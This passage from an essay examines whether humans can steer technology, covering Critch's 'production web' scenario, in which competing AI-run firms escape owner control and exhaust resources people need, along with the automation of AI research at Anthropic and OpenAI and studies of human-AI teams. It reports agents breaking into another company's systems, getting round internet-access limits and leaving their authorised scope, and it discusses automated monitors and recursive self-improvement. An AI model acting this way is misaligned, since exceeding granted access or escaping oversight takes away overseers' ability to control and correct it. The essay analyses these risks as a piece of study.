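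Suppose the firms in the web start out selling $90 billion of goods a year to people and $10 billion to each other. A boycott by human customers would cost them 90% of their sales, so they have to consider what people want. Twenty years later they still sell people $90 billion of goods a year, at lower prices, but they sell each other $900 billion. The same boycott would now cost them about 9% of their sales. The customers have lost most of their influence, but they are better off than before, so a court that looks for harm to consumers would find none, as Critch points out.

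In Critch's story, the boards of these companies gradually become unable to tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals differ from their own, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

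Critch tells the story three times, with the same ending each time. In one version, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The people in front keep changing places, and if one wanders off, the rest carry on, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold back one member. By analogy, fixing or shutting down a single AI company would not be enough if competition among the others stayed the same.

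The story is weakest on shareholders, because competition may determine how a firm produces but not what its owners do with the proceeds. A firm whose AI managers pursued exactly its owners' goals could automate everything, trade at full speed within the web, and still pay out its profits or grow food at a loss when the owners asked. The story's ending therefore requires that owners lose the ability to direct their firms in this way.

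That could happen gradually. Each board might find that weekly consultations with its AI managers made the company slower than its rivals, and tell the managers to consult it monthly, then yearly, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same. Even then, the managers would let their owners suffocate only if they pursued production for its own sake. Critch writes that the firms' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce good business results, so they were never quite what the owners wanted. His production web therefore combines a competitive trap with a failure of alignment (the degree to which a system does what people want). He recommends both building systems that strongly prefer to keep people in charge and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

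### The case that people choose

*Social constructivists* study how particular technologies got their form, and they usually find several groups that wanted different things. The bicycle is their standard example. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and dangerous, while women and older riders wanted a bicycle they could mount safely. Engineers tried dozens of designs, but the laws of mechanics did not determine which group they should please. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until it started winning races. The tyre's success in racing fits Dafoe's emphasis on competition, although people had first decided that racing mattered.

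Constructivists also have a moral objection to determinism, which comes up in Dafoe's interview. People who profit from a harmful technology often say they have no choice, and determinism gives them an excuse. Dafoe works for a company that competes to build advanced AI, though that doesn't make him wrong. He replies that people who want to change history need to know where their efforts will have a lasting effect and where the system will cancel them out.

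If competition tightly determined the path of technology, separate societies should have converged more than they did. *No True Scotland* collects surprising technological divergences from premodern societies and argues that more paths were workable than people naively assume. Some divergences have a practical explanation. Much of the Middle East gave up wheeled carts for camels for more than a thousand years because camels needed no roads and cost less to run. Other divergences may be real alternatives that happened not to meet a stronger rival, and the sample can't show how they would have fared against one.

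In the economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of *directed technical change*, people steer technology through competition, because firms choose which inventions to pursue according to profit. An invention is more profitable when the goods it helps to make are expensive, and also when many workers can use it. These effects can conflict, since goods made by scarce workers tend to be expensive, but a tool for scarce workers has few buyers. Acemoglu used the second effect to explain why American graduates' wages rose even as universities produced more of them, arguing that the additional graduates made a bigger market for tools that graduates use.

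On this theory, anything that changes which inventions are profitable can change what gets invented. For example, a clerk who earns $50,000 costs her employer $62,500 if taxes on her employment are 25%. If a machine that does the same work costs $55,000, including a 5% tax, the company saves $7,500 by buying it, although the clerk is cheaper before tax. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated roughly these rates for the United States in 2020, when they compared taxes on labour with taxes on equipment and software. Equal tax rates would keep the clerk in her job and give inventors less reason to work on replacing her.

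A law of this kind also frees a company from the pump makers' trap, because every firm in the country faces the new price on the same day. The remaining problem is rival countries that keep the old price, as in Critch's third version. Solar power shows that one country can sometimes go first. Germany began paying generous rates for solar electricity in 2000, long before it made commercial sense, and manufacturers, later mostly Chinese, learned to make panels cheaply. Panels now spread because of their low price. Dafoe would doubt how far this generalises. He says that to redirect technology, someone must find two workable paths and then foresee where each one leads. Finding two is hard, because any firm that knew the next workable step could make a fortune from it.

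The journalist Joel Garreau named the optimistic view "Prevail" in his book *Radical Evolution* (2005), which sets out three futures. In Heaven technology perfects people, in Hell it destroys them, and in Prevail people muddle through, with surprises and reversals, and bend their tools to human ends. The futurist Jamais Cascio defends Prevail in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argues that Heaven and Hell are the same story because people have no say in either. He thinks believing this story is dangerous as well as wrong, because people who give up responsibility for their tools leave them to anyone who wants to manipulate others. As evidence, he says computers have strengthened rather than replaced what makes people human, such as love, art, outrage and jokes.

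That evidence doesn't settle the question, because a culture can flourish while it loses influence over everything around it. People could still tell jokes inside the production web. Cascio's point about fatalism is stronger. If two countries would each forgo a weapon as long as the other did, the belief that nobody ever holds back is enough to start a race. But optimism helps only when each side would rather hold back than cheat, which isn't true of the pump makers.

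### Three technologies that people restricted

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were excellent refrigerants and filled most of the world's spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production, and later agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and the ozone layer is recovering. Competition alone would not have brought this about, because a firm that kept using CFCs saved money while other people got the skin cancers.

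But countries gave up little advantage by cutting CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run, and that the benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country took part. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty also put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with them, and rich members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. When factories in eastern China secretly went back to one of the banned gases in the 2010s, scientists detected it in air samples and the emissions soon fell.

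Biological weapons are an example of restraint with almost no enforcement. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 without any system of inspection. The United States gave up little, because germs work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and it already had nuclear weapons. It also had a reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The treaty did not stop a state that wanted the weapons, but complying with it did not put the United States at a disadvantage.

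Human cloning looked close in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it, and there is still no credible report of a cloned child. A country that allowed it would gain almost nothing, since Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts and a cloned child would take twenty years to grow up, like any other. People do clone animals when it is profitable, as with prize cattle and polo ponies.

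In all three cases people got something that competition would not have produced, so Ellul's claim that choices make themselves is too strong. But the advantage they gave up was small each time, so none of the cases shows that people can refuse a technology that determines who wins. Calling an advantage small just because the restriction lasted would be circular, but the American estimate for CFCs, at least, was made before anyone knew the outcome.

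Nuclear weapons are the best example of countries holding back from a technology that would give them a large advantage. Only nine countries have them, though several dozen could probably build them. Many of the rest are protected by a country that has them, so they give up less than it seems. If AI systems come to do most work at a fraction of the cost of people, a country that declined them would give up far more than countries did when they phased out a refrigerant. Its position would be closer to that of Japan in 1853, when American warships it could not match arrived to demand that it open its ports.

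### What leaves room for choice

The cases suggest three ways for a group to decline a useful technology and survive. One is slack, meaning resources or protection beyond what the group needs to stay in the competition. Alexander lists excess resources among the things that hold traps in check, along with physical limits and coordination, and he expects technology to weaken all of them. A simple formula shows how long slack lasts. If a country starts out *L* times as strong as its rival, and the rival's choice of technology makes it grow faster by a fraction *a* each year, the two are level after

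*T* = ln *L* / ln(1 + *a*)

years. A country twice as strong as its rival can hold out for 35 years if the rival gains 2% a year on it, and for almost 350 years if the rival gains 0.2%. The country may get richer the whole time, so what it loses is relative position. Slack also costs whatever the technology would have provided. Under the shoguns, European science reached Japan mainly through a small Dutch trading post at Nagasaki, and the people who paid for that were mostly not the shoguns who had decided on it.

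An enforceable agreement lets rivals decline a technology together without any of them falling behind. It needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty that outweighs the gain from it. The Montreal Protocol had both, because CFCs leave traces in the air and exporters wanted access to members' markets. Detection is far harder for a technology that runs on ordinary computers inside a private building. Members would have to let inspectors see valuable secrets, and compensate those who lose most. An agreement can also stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, and then everyone goes without something useful because nobody wants to be the first to reopen it.

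The remaining way is for one actor to become so dominant that it has no rivals to fear. The shoguns could restrict guns within Japan because they had already defeated every other lord. Hendrycks describes a version for AI, in which a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI, sells it cheaply enough that nobody bothers to compete, and shapes nearly all such systems for everyone's good. He considers this highly improbable. Even if it happened, everyone outside the laboratory would escape the pressure of competition only by depending on a few researchers. Without rivals, there would be no examples of better ways to do things, and nobody else would be strong enough to resist if the researchers' purposes changed.

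## Who sets the direction when machines do AI research

AI research is currently the clearest test of whether people still direct technology, because the machines used in it help determine what the next machines will be. The companies that do most of this research compete hard, and in 2026 they began publishing figures on how much of the work they have handed over to machines.

Research involves choosing a question, doing the work and judging the results. Suppose a laboratory wants its models to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. A person picks that goal, an AI system writes the code and runs two hundred experiments, and a person decides which results are sound enough to build into the next model. The AI system does nearly all the work, but people still set the direction, since a different goal, such as better poetry, would have led to a different model. If the AI system also judges the results,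 the person who picked the goal may no longer be able to tell whether the laboratory is getting closer to it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Machines would then hold all three roles. Anthropic says this has not happened and may never happen, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company already has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

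### Doing the work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. By September the figure was above 90%, according to a stock-market filing that Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

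Anthropic also gives every new model the same speed test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic isn't training its real models 52 times as fast.

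In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task if, given a high-level instruction, it does most of the work from start to finish under a person's supervision (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously (The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

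Claude also produced the ratings. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. If Claude overrates its own contribution, both steps could overstate it. But a constant bias could not explain the rise from less than 1% to 26% within six months, so Claude's role has probably grown a lot.

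OpenAI reports a similar shift. By mid-August, its research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But the agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to an internal study reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

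### Choosing the question

Anthropic says its staff get more open-ended tasks as they gain experience. A new employee might fix an export button that someone has reported as broken. A more experienced one might have to work out how to investigate why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now work out for itself how to investigate a problem like the slow network, but Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals.

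To test models on smaller choices, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose next step was better. The judge preferred the step proposed by Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025, and the step proposed by Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. This sample favored the models because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at such choices, but the test doesn't show that they choose better than researchers do.

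Claude has also run a whole research project, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A training method scored 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

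OpenAI says that people "still set our research priorities", choose which findings to follow up, and decide whether to enlarge, halt or release a system. It also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, and found that very little of the text was high-level planning. This is weak evidence that people do the planning. Dropping a project takes one sentence and carrying one out takes perhaps thousands of lines of code, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it.

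People can also set priorities in name only. A research director who picks one of five proposals that an AI system drafted, based on results it summarised, is like a minister who signs whatever officials give him. She has influence if she could get a different research programme when she wanted one. People can clearly still change how computing power is divided. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to The Business Times. For research that AI itself carried out, the figure was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Its managers could double safety's share, but a rival might then finish its next model before Anthropic does.

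### Judging the result

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no ready-made scoring rule. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers from the original teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers.

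The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own at first, but gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents tried ideas on small data sets that they had picked by hand or made up, and when they found no effect, they presented this as a finding. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that an agent had tested a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

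The agents also had warnings from an AI reviewer, to which each could send drafts. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good the reviewer was, because both papers were bad and it may reject everything.

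Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways as Claude. They do not know how much of AI development depends on this kind of open-ended research. Anthropic argues that great insights come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could advance a long way through the kind of work that agents already do well.

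These failures are consistent with the 97% score, because the agents did well when people had defined success and badly when they had to decide what would count as an answer. Human judgement therefore still matters a great deal, but people are handing over some of it because there is too much to read. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the internal study.

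The same is true of checks on the agents' behaviour. A monitoring system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, go to people, 凤凰网 reports. This could be a sensible division of labour, as when a doctor sees only the patients a nurse refers. But the doctor will probably hear about a missed case when the patient gets worse. If an automated reviewer misses a subtle fault in a training run, the fault may carry over into the next model, which may become the next reviewer.

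People also need somewhere to learn good judgement. The Russian report says that beginners fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. The company was growing fast and changing in other ways, so AI may not be the only cause. But if researchers develop judgement by doing simpler tasks first, a laboratory that gives those tasks to machines may later have fewer people who can tell whether the machines are right.

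### Whether the loop could run by itself

If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could accelerate without anyone adding researchers or computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model it happens if

*r* × *g* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They estimate it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. *c* measures how much capability responds to better algorithms, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate it at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. *g* is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra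 point. With these estimates, *g* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point Claude gained made engineers about 9% more productive. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, and a 9% gain compounded 16 times gives a factor of four. With this estimate, the product of the three terms is about 0.6, so the loop adds to progress but can't keep accelerating it on its own.

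This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

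Rapid progress doesn't by itself show that machines are setting the direction of AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number like an epidemic's reproduction number. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. AI research could pass that threshold before anyone noticed it speeding up, and it could also progress quickly without passing it. METR's later study attributed about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, but Anthropic's researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants.

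Below the threshold, acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding researchers and computers, so the people who pay for them could slow AI by spending less on growth. Above it, progress would speed up even on the existing machines, and someone would have to switch some of them off to slow it. People could still do that, but they would have less time to realise they should.

### Whether people can slow it

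Many of the people who build these systems want to be able to slow down. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

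On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary describes the response in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'.

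On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as a promise to "self-police", the Associated Press reported. He also vowed never to "stifle" AI. His government can intervene, however. Earlier in the year the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' website. That order restricted who could use the models but did not limit how fast Anthropic could build new ones.

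The companies have stopped some of their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was one of several incidents that year in which agents did things they were not authorised to do. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

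In August OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. The power given to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that other models had been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra-class models before the restriction. OpenAI's managers therefore changed which models the company worked on while reducing the total computing power used for this training by only about 2%.

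In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it is unclear from the launch whether the company had solved the problem or had decided that it could wait no longer.

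These pauses are good evidence that people at OpenAI still have influence over its research. They stopped valuable work when they decided it was unsafe, even though competition gave them a reason to continue. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. Its rivals did not have to pause too, and any that kept training would have gained the time OpenAI lost.

Anthropic has the same problem. Less than two months after Amodei's essay, Rai reported that the company had told investors its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since a company can sincerely want every developer to take a precaution and still skip it while its competitors do. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one laboratory would mostly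 change which one leads.

A joint pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Nobody has tried such a pause, so OpenAI's experience is little evidence of whether one would work.

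People outside the laboratories have had some effect by opposing data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is a crude way to influence AI research, because residents can block a data centre but have no say in what its computers would be used for, and the developer may build in another town.

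## When a person adds nothing to a human–machine team

AI laboratories still do most of their research with people and machines working together, and many people hope the rest of the economy will settle into the same pattern. People who worked with machines would not have to compete with them. APA Science's *The robots may come, but the cyborgs are already in the office* presents this as a "third option", besides people doing the work or machines taking it over, and points out that office workers already work jointly with software. It also warns that it may be unclear whether the worker, the algorithm or the company that owns the algorithm directs the partnership.

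The hope can come true only if the team does better than the machine would alone. Otherwise the person's work is detrimental, and an employer gains by ending it.

### When overruling the machine helps

Suppose Ana, the purchasing officer, supervises the system that drafts the pump company's orders. The system drafts 1,000 orders and gets 950 right. Ana approves 900 and replaces the other 100 with her own. Only those 100 can make the team better or worse than the system alone, because the rest go out as the system wrote them.

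Suppose the system had got 80 of those 100 orders right, and Ana gets 60 right. (Both can be right about the same order, since two suppliers may be equally good.) The team then gets 950 − 80 + 60 = 930 orders right, so the company would have done better without her. If the two numbers were swapped, the team would get 950 − 60 + 80 = 970 right. A supervisor improves the score only if they are right more often than the machine in the cases where they overrule it. Ana could be worse than the system at ordinary orders and still be useful, as long as she knew when to step in.

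Ana's checking also has to save the company more than it costs. Six minutes on each of the 1,000 orders comes to 100 hours, or $5,000 at $50 an hour. In the better case she gets 20 more orders right, so her checking pays only if a wrong order costs the company more than $250 on average. Some mistakes cost far more than others, so if she stops one order for valves that would have exploded, she can be wrong about dozens of harmless orders and still be worth her salary.

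*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this condition for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. If the machine is more accurate than the person, and the team keeps every answer on which they agree, the team beats each of them alone if and only if more than half of the person's overrulings are right. The threshold is half because exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree.

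The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves, even if the person stays just as good. Suppose Ana finds and corrects 80% of the system's mistakes, but also spoils 2% of its good orders. When the system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 orders, she corrects 40 and spoils 19, so the company gains 21 good orders. A later version makes only 10 mistakes. Ana now corrects 8 and spoils about 20, and the company loses 12 by keeping her. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* the fraction of its errors that the person corrects and *f* the fraction of its right answers that the person spoils, the person helps only if

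*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Ana's ratio is 40 in both cases. The threshold is 19 for the first system and 99 for the later one.

### Centaur chess

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. People later called such human–machine teams centaurs. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone. The economist Tyler Cowen made centaurs a model for future jobs in his book *Average Is Over* (2013).

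Then chess programs improved until a player who changed a program's move was more likely to make it worse than better. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, almost every game now ends in a draw. But it is unusually hard for a person to add anything in chess. The rules define what counts as winning, and the program has the full position, so the player has no relevant information that the program lacks.

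### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the first large review of human–AI teams, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared each team with the person alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the two. When people were better than the AI, the teams outperformed them by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the teams did an average of 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

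One set of experiments in the review used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it tend to overrule the machine when they shouldn't.

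Most of those AI systems were simple classifiers, so the result might have changed with systems that can converse and explain themselves. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers report on a self-updating review that covers only generative AI and included 420 papers by October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall has persisted with better AI, but the two reviews' uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is not evidence that teams have got worse.

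The newer figure has several weaknesses. Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, and leaving out the 8 most unusual ones reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because it sets them against the higher of two scores, which luck tends to inflate. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the systems in it are older than those now in use. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain this.

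*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In another trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

One possible explanation was that physicians didn't know how to use the system. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and discussed where they disagreed. In their trial of 70 clinicians, those who used it scored 82% if they gave their opinion first and 85% if the AI gave its opinion first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract). The difference between the AI and the teams was not statistically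 significant, so better design may have closed most of the gap, though the teams still did not outperform the AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 736 dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the paper's counts imply that the system alone was right about 87.5% of the time. By this measure, the AI helped the physicians a great deal, but their final answers were still less accurate than the AI's own. In 219 cases, either the physician or the system was right at first, but not both. The physicians rejected the system's answer in 92 of these cases and were right in only 31 of them.

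Campagner and colleagues found the same pattern in some of the seven clinical studies they analysed. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer when the AI disagreed in 440 cases and were right in 202, slightly fewer than half. In a study of colorectal lesions, endoscopists did so in 1,205 cases and were right in 954. Teams beat both the clinicians and the AI in only three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians had been more accurate than the AI.

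| Task | Source | People alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Written patient cases | Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Dermatology questions | Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | about 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Knee scans | Campagner and colleagues | 76% | 80% | 77% |
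| Spinal X-rays | Campagner and colleagues | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal lesions | Campagner and colleagues | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That may happen, but their figures can be explained without it. A better machine makes fewer mistakes, so even people who remained just as willing and able to correct it would start to fail the condition, as Ana did.

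### Advice that spreads the machine's mistakes

A supervisor adds something only by being right where the machine is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens in work such as spotting deception by an AI or judging whether a planned action is safe. They gave 3,957 questions to 416 online workers and to AI models. Committees of three workers got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. The committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

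The difficulty was knowing whether to believe the person or the machine. Shi and colleagues tried rules such as taking the more confident answer. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used different questions and found a gain of only 0.4 points.

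Helping the workers created another problem, because it made them less useful as a check on the machine. When Shi and colleagues showed them three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each, the committees did better on questions that Sonnet had got right, but their accuracy on questions it had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the committees made more of Sonnet's mistakes. These workers were not experts, and Shi and colleagues had chosen tasks that are difficult for AI models, so the figures may not carry over to a hospital or a law firm.

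The physicians in the dermatology study had a similar weakness. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that showing people relevant evidence can make them less cautious even when it doesn't prove the point.

A person's mistakes can also spread to the machine. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A company that wants a second opinion may have to keep the person and the machine apart until both have answered, which makes working together less convenient.

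### Where people still add something

People have an advantage when they know something the machine doesn't. In the standard example, given by the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s, a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone only when the AI's ability is within a certain range. A weaker AI does more harm than good because the person misuses its advice, and a stronger one does better without the person. This range narrows as the two share more information.

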